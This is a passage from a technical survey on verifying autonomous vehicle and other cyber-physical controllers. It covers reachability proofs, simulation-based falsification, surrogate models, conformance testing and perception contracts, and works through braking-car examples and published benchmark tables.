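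Akinwande and colleagues tested this on three systems adapted from the ARCH competition's benchmarks, each with one vehicle or body. They used networks half the size, the same size and twice the size of those in the competition. The backward sets they computed were tighter than those of HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool. After five steps back from the unsafe region, the boxes were over 40 times smaller for the simple car and over 2,900 times smaller for attitude control.

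The gain in total run time is less consistent. A single forward run can establish both that the system avoids the unsafe states and that it reaches its goal, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. The table shows seconds for the medium networks:

| System | Forward analysis, both properties | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
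| Simple car | 1,158 | 260 | 261 | 521 |
| Attitude control | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 | 10,808 |

For the simple car, FABRIC took less than half the time, although only 3 of its 50 steps were backward. This may be because the last forward steps are especially slow, but FABRIC also divided the forward part into shorter runs, and the published times don't separate the two effects. The researchers chose the number of backward steps by hand and left automating this choice to future work.

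The safety proofs hold only at the sampled instants. The simple car starts at 1.5 units per second with a step of 0.2 seconds, so it moves 0.3 units between checks. The forbidden square is 0.4 units wide, and a car could cut across a corner without being inside the square at any check. The published operating region limits the car's speed to between −1 and 1, which excludes the starting speed, though this may be a misprint. If the experiments used that region, the backward analysis would have missed any car that approached the square faster than 1 unit per second.

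### When the controller sees pictures

A reachability tool needs a formula for the network's input. The largest input in the 2026 competition has 12 numbers, each a position, speed or angle from the motion model. A camera image has thousands of numbers, which depend on everything in view. No practical equation gives the image a car's camera would capture from each possible position among arbitrary obstacles, but a simulator can render that image.

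Elimelech and colleagues therefore search over the car's surroundings instead of its sensor signals. Their test car drives along a winding track, steered by a neural network that takes in images of 100 by 50 pixels and was trained by reinforcement learning (repeated trial and error). They place three round obstacles on the track and search for a layout that makes the car crash.

The method grows a tree, like the sampling-based planners described earlier, but each node is a complete obstacle layout together with the car's run through it. To create a new node, the search moves one or more obstacles and finds the first moment at which the car's observations would differ. The run before that moment stays valid, so the search simulates only the rest again.

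The researchers ran each search 20 times on tracks of three lengths. The table shows the average number of layouts tested before a crash, followed by the average number of control steps simulated:

| Search | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layouts | 84; 3,009 | 182; 11,564 | 240; 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96; 3,457 | 193; 12,586 | 211; 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59; 2,199 | 123; 7,901 | 156; 14,411 |
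| Tree search, simpler version | 57; 1,766 | 96; 4,703 | 110; 7,518 |
| Tree search, full version | 72; 2,397 | 88; 4,524 | 120; 8,250 |

On the long track, the simpler tree search needed about a third as much simulation as testing random layouts. Most of the saving came from testing fewer layouts, and the rest from reusing parts of earlier runs. Elimelech and colleagues caution that the method won't always perform better, and one car on one family of tracks is a narrow basis for comparison.

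On the short track, the random search needed 84 layouts on average to find a crash, so the car crashes in roughly 1.2% of random layouts. The same calculation gives about 0.4% for the long track. Crashes would be harder to find with a much better controller, and the relative speed of the searches might change.

Some crashes may also have been unavoidable. The track is 1.6 units wide and the obstacles are 0.2 wide, so three of them side by side always leave an opening of at least 0.25. The car is 0.2 wide and changes its steering angle by at most 10 degrees per second, so it may be unable to line up with such a narrow opening in time.

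These crashes involve the camera, the network and the car's motion together. They don't show how far the network misjudged an obstacle's position. Such errors in real sensors raise separate questions about the model.

### Several learned agents at once

In both two-vehicle benchmarks of the 2026 competition, a neural network controls only one vehicle. In one, the front car brakes on a fixed command, and in the other, the intruder aircraft flies level, so neither reacts to the vehicle under test. Proving properties of two networks that respond to each other is harder.

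A tool that accepts any chain of elementary operations can treat two networks and the motion of both vehicles as one large function, but the analysis would take far more computation. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and 3,466 seconds for one quadrotor. With the same splits, two quadrotors would need 1,024 × 1,024 pieces, or about a million, which would take 41 days at the same rate. Each piece would also be harder to analyze because it would have 24 variables and two networks. If both aircraft in the vertical encounter used the nine networks, the analysis would have to allow for up to 81 combinations of previous advice.

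An engineer could try to use contracts between the vehicles to avoid analyzing them jointly. The cruise control proof already has this form, but it assumes that the car ahead brakes on one exact command. The network-controlled car brakes differently, so the proof doesn't apply to a third car behind it, even one with the same network. To extend the proof to a line of cars, the engineer would first have to bound every braking pattern the network can produce, then prove that a following car stays safe whichever pattern the car ahead follows.

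## Combining the search and the proof

When Verse reported a possible violation for three cars on a curved road, the alarm could have been real or spurious. An engineer can often find out which by using the two methods in turn. Simulations from the starting states that triggered the alarm may produce a collision, which would confirm that it is real. If they don't, the engineer can divide those states into smaller sets and repeat the proof on each, since a smaller starting set usually has a tighter over-approximation.

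### The combined procedure

1. Search the whole starting set for a violation by simulation. If the search finds one, repair the fault and start again.
2. Once the search stops finding violations, compute an over-approximation up to the horizon. If it contains no unsafe state, mark the starting set as proved safe. If at some moment it contains only unsafe states, every trajectory violates the requirement, so mark the starting set as shown unsafe.
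3. In all other cases, treat the result as an alarm and replay it, by simulating from the starting states that seem to lead to the overlap.
4. If a replayed run violates the requirement, the alarm is real. Go back to the first step and repair the fault.
5. If no replayed run does, split the starting set and repeat from the second step on each piece.
6. Stop splitting when the pieces reach a minimum size or the computing time runs out, and mark whatever remains as undecided.

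An engineer who wants to find the system's limits instead of repairing it can record each violation and keep splitting. Either way, the process divides the starting set into up to three regions: proved safe, shown unsafe and undecided. An undecided piece may contain no violation, but the engineer has no proof of that and should treat it as unsafe for now.

For linear systems, *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) automates much of this procedure. An earlier method tested whether the whole reachable set satisfied each comparison in the formula, a test that often fails when the set is large. Suppose a car must drive below 50 or be in the left lane, and one half of the reachable set meets the first condition while the other half meets the second. The set as a whole meets neither condition, although every trajectory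 satisfies the requirement. The newer verifier therefore tracks which starting states and inputs satisfy each comparison at each moment. It needs no manual tuning, returns a violating trajectory if the system is unsafe, and always finishes on decidable problems.

### A car approaching a stopped car

An example with invented numbers is small enough to check by hand. A car drives at v metres per second towards a stopped car 2v metres ahead. Its brakes respond after 0.5 seconds and then slow it by 4 m/s². It covers 0.5v metres during the delay and v²/8 metres while braking, so the final gap is:

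2v − 0.5v − v²/8 = 1.5v − v²/8

The final gap must be at least 1 metre. The horizon is 4 seconds, long enough for a car travelling at up to 14 m/s to stop.

Suppose first that the starting speed is between 8 and 10 m/s. Simulations at 8, 9 and 10 m/s end with gaps of 4, 3.375 and 2.5 metres, so the search finds no violation. The proof tool then stores the starting set as a box, with a gap between 16 and 20 metres and a speed between 8 and 10 m/s. The box ignores the link between gap and speed, so it includes a car that starts 16 metres away at 10 m/s. That car needs 17.5 metres to stop, so its final gap is −1.5 metres and the tool raises an alarm. The alarm is false because a car at 10 m/s starts 20 metres away.

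Splitting the range of speeds removes the alarm:

| Starting speed (m/s) | Smallest starting gap in the box | Longest stopping distance | Proved bound on the final gap | True smallest final gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 16 m | 17.5 m | −1.5 m | 2.5 m | Alarm, split |
| 8 to 9 | 16 m | 14.625 m | 1.375 m | 3.375 m | Proved safe |
| 9 to 10 | 18 m | 17.5 m | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | Alarm, split |
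| 9 to 9.5 | 18 m | 16.03 m | 1.97 m | 2.97 m | Proved safe |
| 9.5 to 10 | 19 m | 17.5 m | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | Proved safe |

In every row, the bound is too low by 2 metres for each m/s of width, so halving a piece's width halves the error. The proof takes five attempts and ends with three safe pieces. A tool that preserved the link between gap and speed might have needed only one attempt.

If the starting speed can go up to 12 m/s, simulation immediately finds a violation, because the final gap at that speed is 0. One repair is to increase the starting gap from 2v to 2.1v metres, which leaves a final gap of 1.2 metres at 12 m/s. The procedure then starts again, because the earlier proofs were about a different model.

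If the engineer instead wants to know the highest safe speed, splitting can locate it. The formula puts the true boundary near 11.29 m/s. With a minimum piece width of 0.0625 m/s, the procedure ends with this map:

| Starting speed (m/s) | Region |
|---|---|
| 8 to 11.1875 | Proved safe |
| 11.1875 to 11.4375 | Undecided |
| 11.4375 to 12 | Shown unsafe |

A box is unsafe if even its largest final gap violates the requirement. In the box with speeds between 11.75 and 12 m/s, the largest starting gap is 24 metres and the shortest stopping distance is 23.13 metres. The final gap is therefore at most 0.87 metres, so every car in the box violates the requirement.

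With pieces a quarter as wide, the undecided strip shrinks from 0.25 to 0.0625 m/s. It never disappears, because some piece always contains the boundary. Simulation finds individual violations inside the strip, such as a final gap of 0.97 metres at 11.3125 m/s, but a violation at one speed doesn't show whether nearby speeds are safe. In practice, the engineer might set a limit of 11 m/s instead of dividing the range further.

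### Tracing an alarm to its starting states

The first alarm in the example came from a starting state that the model doesn't permit. An engineer who replayed the alarm from that state would see a collision and might repair a fault that doesn't exist. Before accepting a replayed violation, the engineer should check that its starting state and inputs are permitted.

Knowing which permitted states to replay also helps. Some set representations, unlike boxes, preserve the link between each starting state and the final state it leads to, because each point in the final set has the same coefficients as the starting state it came from. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) uses this link to divide the starting set into safe and potentially violating states, and to pick a starting point and input for a violating trajectory. The paper argues that this is much more efficient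 than searching the whole starting set, and compares it with simulated annealing in S-TaLiRo.

Harmless replays don't prove that an alarm is spurious, so the engineer can dismiss the alarm only after a tighter proof succeeds on every piece of the set that raised it.

### Reachable sets that narrow the search

In the basic procedure, a reachable set only determines where to simulate next, but it can also restrict what an optimiser tries within each search. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) does this for hybrid automata with linear motion.

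Their reachability tool, XSpeed, first looks for a sequence of modes that may lead to an unsafe state, such as cruise, change lane, cruise. The optimiser then chooses a separate piece of trajectory for each mode, described by its starting state and its duration. At first the pieces don't join up. The optimiser adjusts them to reduce the total of:

- the distance between the end of each piece, after any reset, and the start of the next
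- the distance between the end of each piece and the guard for the next switch
- the distance between the end of the last piece and the unsafe states.

When the total reaches zero, the pieces form a single trajectory that ends in an unsafe state. This method is called trajectory splicing. For a car with two variables and three modes, the optimiser chooses two starting values and a duration for each piece, which makes nine numbers in total.

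The reachable sets limit those numbers. If the over-approximation shows that a car can start its lane change only between 10 and 14 metres along the road, the optimiser can ignore all other positions. To limit the durations as well, Bogomolov and colleagues add a clock that restarts at every switch.

After the optimiser produces a trajectory, a separate routine checks at sampled times that each piece satisfies its mode's invariant. The optimiser doesn't check this itself, because that would require a condition at every instant. If the routine finds a violation, it adds a penalty at the times where it occurs and the optimiser runs again.

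The researchers tested the method on 19 problems from four models: an object that moves across a grid with different motion in each square, an oscillator, an oscillator with filters, and a platoon of vehicles. The optimiser found a counterexample for all 19 problems when it used the limits from the reachable sets, but for only seven without them. Both versions used mode sequences from the same reachability analysis, so the improvement comes from the limits.

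The effect on speed was mixed. In four of the seven problems that both versions solved, the version with limits took longer to find its first counterexample:

| Problem | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 55 s | 8 s |
| Grid 4 | 253 s | 209 s |
| Grid 5 | 5,480 s | 1,144 s |
| Grid 6 | 213 s | 1,788 s |
| Grid 8 | 359 s | 606 s |
| Grid 9 | 1,729 s | 1,472 s |
| Platoon 1 | 1.58 s | 1.60 s |

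Checking spurious alarms can take up most of the running time. For one grid problem, the reachability analysis produced 275 mode sequences that might lead to an unsafe state. The optimiser spent more than ten hours trying 231 of them before it found a counterexample, and it never found a second one.

Some of the other 274 sequences may still be real. On the first grid problem, the optimiser found two counterexamples without limits but only one with them. If the over-approximation is sound, the limits can't exclude a violating trajectory, so the optimiser must have missed one when it used them. Bogomolov and colleagues correctly state that a sequence without a zero-cost solution has no counterexample, but an optimiser that stops at a local minimum doesn't show that no such solution exists.

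The pruning is therefore sound for the linear model, up to the number of switches that the analysis explores. This extends to the real system only if the model includes the real system's behaviours. The optimiser accepts a total cost of up to 10⁻⁶, which may leave small gaps between the pieces of a counterexample, so an engineer should rerun each trajectory as one continuous simulation.

These tests were not multi-agent in the sense of the highway scenario. The two platoon problems involve several vehicles, but the tool receives them as one automaton with 11 variables and two modes, one of which is for lost communication. The researchers didn't vary the number of vehicles.

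### A learned model that proposes the next simulation

XSpeed needs the equations of motion. If the engineer has only a simulator, a tool can learn approximate equations from simulated runs and apply reachability analysis to those. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, present FReaK, which repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the original system and record the results.
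2. Fit a linear surrogate model to the recorded runs.
3. Compute the surrogate's reachable set and find the trajectory in it with the lowest robustness value.
4. Run that trajectory's starting state and inputs on the original system. If the run violates the requirement, stop. Otherwise, add it to the data and return to step 2.

A spurious alarm therefore costs one simulation and helps to improve the surrogate.

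The surrogate is linear even though the original system usually isn't. FReaK uses Koopman linearisation, which adds functions of the state, called observables, as extra variables. Suppose that at each step x halves and y grows by x². The rule for y is not linear. If we add the variable z = x², then x halves, z falls to a quarter of its value and y grows by z, and all three rules are linear. Few systems become exactly linear with a finite number of observables, so FReaK fits the best linear rules it can, with some error.

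Linear rules make the third step feasible. The robustness value consists of nested minimums and maximums, which the optimiser represents with yes-or-no variables that record which term is smallest or largest. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. A follow-up paper, *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025), identifies this step as the bottleneck and replaces the yes-or-no variables with weights. It reports large savings in computation and fewer simulations. It also weights the data when fitting the surrogate, to compensate for the surrogate's inaccuracies.

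On the 2022 ARCH benchmarks, Bak and colleagues report that FReaK needed fewer simulations on average than every competing tool on 16 of 19 requirements. It was also the only tool to consistently find counterexamples for three requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides a later comparison. The table shows the average number of simulations when each team chose the shape of its input signals, with the number of successful trials in brackets if it was below ten. CC4 and CCx are two more requirements on the gaps between the five cars.

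| Requirement | Uniform random | ForeSee | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | none found | 406.2 (5) | 4.8 |
| AT6b | 251.3 | 171.5 | 6.2 |
| CC4 | none found | 477.4 (7) | 176.7 |
| CC5 | 28.5 | 68.6 | 48.2 |
| CCx | 338.1 (7) | 157.7 | 110.5 |

On CC5, FReaK needed more simulations on average than random search. Its median was lower, at 10 compared with 14, so a few long trials probably raised its average. These counts exclude the time FReaK spends on fitting, reachability analysis and optimisation, so the method is most attractive when each simulation is slow.

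The reachable set encloses only the surrogate's behaviour. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) used simulation to measure the errors of such models, some with about 70 observables. The relative errors stayed below a few per cent, but the paper left deriving error bounds to future work. Even a 2% error is large for some requirements. At a speed of 120 it is 2.4, while full throttle violates AT1 by only 0.2. So if FReaK's surrogate shows no violation, the original system may still have one. FReaK's counterexamples are reliable because they come from runs of the original system.

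Newer work tries to close this gap. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) aims to enclose the true reachable set. In a simulated chemical reactor, its computed sets contained the states reached by random simulations, though such simulations can miss extreme states. *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty* (2025) offers a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. With a reliable bound of either kind, a tool like FReaK could also mark parts of the starting set as safe.

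Another way to handle a counterexample that works only on the surrogate is to prevent the search from returning it again. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) introduces FlexiFal, which has a version that uses a neural network as the surrogate. According to Khandait and colleagues, this version adds constraints to the requirement to rule out the spurious counterexample. Such a constraint might also exclude a real violation nearby, whereas retraining leaves the whole input space open to the search.

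The FReaK test closest to a multi-agent problem was the line of five cars, four of which follow a fixed rule. The surrogate predicts all five positions together, so the results don't show how well the method would work on agents that change modes independently.

### Discarding safe branches of control code

A controller written as ordinary code creates a different problem. If the code has four branches and runs ten times, it can follow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of branches. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses reachability analysis to discard most of these sequences before the search begins.

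RampoNN first analyses the code to find the range of commands each branch can produce. In the water tank benchmark, for example, one branch runs when the water level is between 5 and 7 and sets the inflow to (7 − level)/2, so its commands lie between 0 and 1. RampoNN then builds a tree of branch sequences. For each partial sequence, it uses a neural network model of the physical system to bound the future states, and a second network to turn those into bounds on the robustness value:

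- If the lower bound is above zero, RampoNN marks the sequence as safe and discards everything that follows from it.
- If the upper bound is below zero, it marks the sequence as unsafe.
- If the bounds lie on either side of zero, it extends the sequence by one more branch. At the end of the horizon, it passes any sequence that is still uncertain to S-TaLiRo, which searches for a violation.

RampoNN also discards a branch when the computed states can't satisfy its condition. Tsujio and colleagues say the tree makes the work grow only linearly with the horizon, but that depends on the pruning. If every sequence stays uncertain, the tree still has a million leaves.

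Tight bounds are therefore essential. RampoNN's networks use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLU neurons. A polynomial in Bernstein form always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients. For x − x² with x between 0 and 1, the coefficients are 0, 0.5 and 0, so the bounds are 0 and 0.5. The true range is 0 to 0.25. Ordinary interval arithmetic treats x and x² as unrelated and gives bounds of −1 and 1.

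The researchers compared the two kinds of network on a model of a car engine. They measured how much larger the computed set was than a box around 10 million sampled outputs:

| Network | Parameters | Mean squared error | Excess volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers of 256 | 133,122 | 0.319 | 293% |
| Bernstein, 3 layers of 256, degree 3 | 136,194 | 0.248 | 135% |
| ReLU, 4 layers of 2,048 | 12.6 million | 0.143 | 847,053% |
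| Bernstein, 4 layers of 2,048, degree 8 | 12.7 million | 0.0014 | 1,691% |

The advantage is modest for the small networks and enormous for the large ones. But the most accurate Bernstein networks also have loose bounds. For the largest one, the paper gives the computed set's excess volume over the sampled set as 19.0082% in its text and 1,900.82% in its table. The published volumes support the larger figure, which means the computed set is about 20 times the size of the sampled one.

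The main experiment used two systems, each with a requirement that had to hold for 30 seconds. The water level in a tank had to stay at or below 8, and a car's speed had to stay below 100 mph or its engine speed below 4,300 rpm. Each controller had four branches, the horizon ranged from 2 to 10 steps, and each run had a three-hour limit. S-TaLiRo, run by itself, timed out before it found any of the violations that need long sequences. A ReLU version of RampoNN marked almost every sequence as uncertain and also timed out. An earlier tool by the same team, which searches the tree without neural network bounds, found some violations but fewer than RampoNN. On the car system with a ten-step horizon, only RampoNN found the violations that need long sequences.

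Tsujio and colleagues report that RampoNN speeds up the search for violations by up to 98.27%. If this means a reduction in search time, the search would take about one fifty-eighth as long. They don't specify which system, horizon or competing tool the figure refers to, so an engineer can't use it to predict the gain on another problem.

The RampoNN paper also describes a repair exercise. RampoNN found a violation in a one-line engine controller after 0.667 minutes of analysis. The developer added a safety mode for speeds above 80, and RampoNN found a new violation in the switch to that mode after 1.07 minutes. After a second repair, RampoNN ran for 17 minutes and found no violation. Every change has to go back to the start of the procedure because a repair can introduce a new violation, as the first one did here.

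The second repair is less convincing. Tsujio and colleagues write that RampoNN classified every sequence as safe, but also that S-TaLiRo then searched the few uncertain ones. If any were uncertain, the repair has not been proven safe. They also use the repaired program as the engine benchmark in the main experiment, where RampoNN found violations. Perhaps the two experiments used different starting states or horizons.

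RampoNN's pruning is sound for the neural network model, but it is sound for the physical system only if the model's error never exceeds a bound that Tsujio and colleagues assume. The tool enlarges the computed states by this bound at every step. The test errors they publish are averages, which don't limit the worst case. If the error exceeds the bound anywhere, RampoNN can discard a dangerous sequence, and S-TaLiRo will never examine it. Neither test involved more than one agent.

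### Proving that a violation exists

An over-approximation can show that a violation exists only when the whole set is unsafe at some moment. An inner approximation is more useful for this purpose. It lies inside the reachable set, so a real trajectory reaches each of its states. If it contains even one unsafe state, the model has a violation.

For the stopped car, two simulations are enough to show that every final gap between 0 and 4 metres is reachable. Starting speeds of 8 and 12 m/s lead to final gaps of 4 and 0 metres, and the final gap changes continuously with the starting speed, so every gap in between occurs at some speed between 8 and 12 m/s.

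Here the run at 12 m/s is already a counterexample, but the same reasoning can prove that a violation exists even when no simulation has found one. SwarmFuzzBinary, a drone-swarm testing tool by Yao and colleagues, uses this reasoning to search for a collision between a run that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right. For a system with modes, a proof has to establish continuity separately for each sequence of modes, because the outcome can jump where the sequence changes.

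Inner approximations also help the engineer judge an alarm. Over the range from 8 to 12 m/s, a single box gives final gaps between −8 and 12 metres, while the inner approximation covers 0 to 4. The true range contains the inner approximation and lies inside the box, so at most 16 of the box's 20 metres are error. When the two sets are close together, splitting can't improve the result much, and the engineer should look for a repair instead.

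If the model includes disturbances, an inner approximation shows only that some disturbance causes a violation. To show that the controller is at fault, and not an extreme disturbance, an engineer needs the stronger result that every disturbance leads to the violation. FABRIC's backward analysis requires the same distinction between "may" and "must".

### Dividing effort between the two methods

The engineer can compare two numbers after each round. The lowest robustness value in the simulations is an upper limit on the true worst case, and the value guaranteed by the over-approximation is a lower limit. For the stopped car between 8 and 10 m/s, the simulations gave a margin of 1.5 metres above the requirement, while the first proof guaranteed only −2.5. The distance between the two numbers and their position relative to zero suggest what to do next:

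| Simulated margin | Proved margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Well above zero | Well below zero | Split the starting set or use a more precise set representation |
| Just above zero | Below zero | Simulate more around the worst run |
| Well above zero | Just below zero | Split once more |
| Below zero | Any | Repair the fault, unless the aim is to map the limits |
| Above zero | Unchanged after several splits | Change the time step or the reachability engine |

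Early on, most of the effort should go to simulation. If a simulation takes 1 second and a proof attempt takes 10 minutes, each attempt takes as long as 600 simulations. One rough proof attempt is still worthwhile at this stage because it might succeed, and if it doesn't, the alarm shows which agents and times to examine first.

With many agents, the engineer should split only the variables that affect the alarm. If the alarm concerns one pair out of ten vehicles, halving only that pair's position and speed ranges gives 16 pieces, compared with about a million if the ranges of all ten vehicles are halved. If the pair reacts to a third vehicle, this may not be enough, and the engineer can then split that vehicle's ranges too.

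The minimum piece size should depend on how precisely anyone can control the starting state. If a car can hold its speed only to within 0.1 m/s, keeping it out of the undecided strip is better than dividing the strip into pieces of 0.01 m/s.

When one simulation takes hours, the engineer can use a surrogate model to choose which simulations to run, as in FReaK, but should reserve part of the budget for the original simulator. After the last repair, the engineer has to run both falsification and the reachability proof again on the final version.

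### How each method can mislead the other

Reusing runs from the search can undermine the proof. DryVR's guarantee for a fitted discrepancy bound assumes randomly drawn runs. A guided search produces runs that cluster around suspicious inputs, so the guarantee does not hold for a bound fitted to them. A surrogate trained on the same runs may be accurate near those inputs but poor everywhere else.

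An engineer may also spend days trying to prove a false claim because a long search found no violation. If the proof keeps failing on the same small piece, the engineer should concentrate a new search there.

Conversely, a loose proof can misdirect the search. Suppose a tool ranks pieces by their proved bounds and searches the lowest first. For the stopped car, the bound is −1.5 metres for the piece from 8 to 10 m/s and 0.85 metres for the piece from 11.25 to 11.3125 m/s. The tool would search the first piece, which contains no violation, before the second, which contains one. Comparing pieces of equal width reduces this error, as does including simulated margins in the ranking.

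Unsound pruning is more dangerous because the search never returns to the discarded region. An engineer can test for it by simulating a random sample from every region the tool has marked as safe. If 300 independent runs produce no violation, the failure rate under that sampling distribution is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If a run does produce a violation and the engineer has ruled out numerical error, then the proof tool, its surrogate or its translation of the scenario is wrong. Every region whose proof depends on that error needs a new proof.

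## From a verified model to a claim about the real system

The proof about the stopping car covers a car whose brakes respond after exactly 0.5 seconds and then slow it by exactly 4 m/s². No real car brakes so regularly. A sound tool can show that no trajectory of the model violates the requirement, but the result applies on the road only if the model's behaviours include those of the real car. Engineers call this relation conformance, and it can fail in several places:

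- Vehicle dynamics: Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, fitted one brake model separately to eight test-bench stops with the same disk and pads. One gain in the model ranged from 2.2 to 4.1 as temperature and surface conditions changed.
- Timing: the hydraulic unit on that test bench took 0.14 seconds to react to a command. A car at 30 m/s travels 4.2 metres in that time.
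- Communication: at the same speed, a position report that arrives 0.2 seconds late is 6 metres out of date. A Verse sensor observes the current state, so the engineer has to allow for such delays in the error bound.
- Perception: a camera system may miss a car in fog altogether, which no bound of half a metre covers.
- People and machines outside the analysis: a proof about three cars doesn't cover a fourth car, a cyclist or a driver who ignores the modelled rule.

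### Checking the model against recorded runs

Conformance testing compares the model with recordings of the real system:

1. Record real runs. Each recording needs the starting state, the inputs, the measured outputs and their times. For a system with modes, it also needs the starting mode, as in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024).
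2. Compute the model's reachable set for the same starting state and inputs.
3. Check whether the set contains the measurement at every recorded time.
4. If it doesn't, enlarge the disturbance bounds by as little as possible until the sets contain every recording.
5. Repeat the safety proof, because the old one covered fewer behaviours.

*Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) formulates the third step as the condition that the measurement yₘ(t) must lie in the reachable set R⁽ᵐ⁾(t) for every run m and time t. For the fourth step, Lützow and colleagues use a linear program that minimises the size of the reachable sets while keeping every measurement inside them.

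Suppose an engineer brakes the car from 10 m/s four times on a dry test track. The original model predicts a stopping distance of exactly 17.5 metres, so the first run contradicts it. The engineer keeps the model's 0.5-second delay and widens its range of decelerations after each run. The last column shows the highest starting speed at which the car stops at least 1 metre behind the stationary car, given a starting gap of 2v metres.

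| Run | Stopping distance | Deceleration that explains it | Bounds after the run (m/s²) | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 m | 3.97 m/s² | 3.96 to 4.00 | 11.17 m/s |
| 2 | 17.2 m | 4.10 m/s² | 3.96 to 4.10 | 11.17 m/s |
| 3 | 17.9 m | 3.88 m/s² | 3.87 to 4.10 | 10.90 m/s |
| 4 | 18.6 m | 3.68 m/s² | 3.67 to 4.10 | 10.30 m/s |

In the original model, this limit was 11.29 m/s. With the new bounds, a car that starts at 11 m/s, within the range covered by the earlier safety proof, can stop less than 2 centimetres from the car ahead.

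Weaker braking may not explain the fourth run. A delay of 0.61 seconds followed by braking at 4 m/s² also gives a stopping distance of 18.6 metres. The two explanations differ at 5 m/s, where the car would stop in 5.9 metres with weaker braking and 6.2 metres with a longer delay. The engineer should compare the whole recording, not just the final position, because the recorded speed shows when the car began to slow down.

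Checking each instant separately is still too weak for some requirements. Suppose a car must never change lanes, and every trajectory of the model stays in the lane where it started, either left or right. The reachable set then contains both lanes at every moment, so a recording of the real car changing lanes passes the check even though it violates the requirement.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three conformance relations. Reachset conformance, the kind tested above, is enough for requirements such as "never closer than 1 metre". Requirements that link different moments generally need trace conformance, meaning the model can reproduce each recording from start to finish. Simulation conformance also requires the internal states to match, so the engineer must also measure them.

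### How much a finite set of runs supports

A fifth stop, on a wet road, might take 19.4 metres and lower the speed limit to 9.69 m/s. The next run may not fit the model even if all the earlier ones did. Exact conformance covers every permitted starting state, every input and every way the system might respond, and Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff point out that finite data can't certify it. A single run outside the reachable sets disproves it.

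Recordings can support a statement about probability. Lützow and colleagues assume that the recorded runs and the next run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the engineer fits p bounds to n runs, the probability that a new run stays inside the reachable sets is then, on average over possible data sets, at least

1 − p/(n + 1).

The stopping car has two fitted bounds and four runs, which gives 60%. Reaching 95% takes 39 runs, and 99% takes 199.

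Coverage for a particular data set can fall below the average, so Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also give a lower bound on coverage with a stated confidence. For a pendulum model with five fitted bounds, 500 runs are enough to support at least 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%, and about 1,160 runs are enough for 98% at the same confidence. They tested the method on 2,400 simulated data sets. Coverage fell below the 99%-confidence bound in five of them, compared with the roughly 24 that the theory allows.

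Both results hold only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. Four stops from 10 m/s on a dry road don't justify any percentage for wet roads or other speeds.

In the brake experiment, Lützow and colleagues fitted six bounds to six of the eight stops, and the reachable sets also contained the other two. Those two weren't a hard test, because both were on dry surfaces and all eight stops used the same commanded pressure. The formula guarantees only 14% coverage in this case, and the researchers say that a useful guarantee would need considerably more runs with more varied inputs. For a neural network model of the hydraulic unit, they fitted 18 bounds to eight runs, and the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

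Lützow and colleagues then doubled a gain in the pressure controller and recorded one more stop. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the measured pressure left the old reachable sets. The update raised one bound from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. The new sets contain the new run by construction, so this isn't evidence that they will contain the next one. The researchers write that repeating the reachability analysis re-establishes the safety assessment, but that claim seems too strong after a single run of the changed system. They say elsewhere that a formal guarantee requires enough measurements taken after the change.

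For several agents, the engineer can fit each vehicle's model separately and then connect the models. Lützow and colleagues prove that connecting systems in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves conformance. In a loop, each input must depend only on outputs from earlier time steps, a delay similar to the one that made circular contracts safe.

The guaranteed probability falls as vehicles are added, because it depends on the total number of fitted bounds. With six bounds per vehicle and 119 runs, the guarantee is 95% for one vehicle but only 50% for ten. Restoring it to 95% for ten vehicles takes 1,199 runs. These runs also have to resemble what each vehicle experiences among the others, so recordings of a car alone on a test track are not suitable.

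### Bounding the error of a learned sensor

A perception contract limits how wrong a learned sensor may be under stated conditions. The magazine Nautilus compares this to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver can still obey the speed limit by keeping the reading at least 5 miles per hour below it.

In formal terms, a contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of possible sensor outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

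- Conformance: for every state x and every permitted environment, such as a range of light levels, the sensor's output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system meets its requirement whichever output in M(x) the controller receives.

A wider set makes the conformance condition easier to meet but the correctness condition harder to prove. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* introduced perception contracts and tested them on lane tracking for an electric vehicle and on a farm robot that follows crop rows.

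*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also searches for the conditions under which a contract can work. Its algorithm samples states and environments, fits a centre and a radius for the sensor's output at each state, and checks whether the controller succeeds for every output within that radius. If the check fails, the algorithm narrows the range of environments around a nominal one and starts again.

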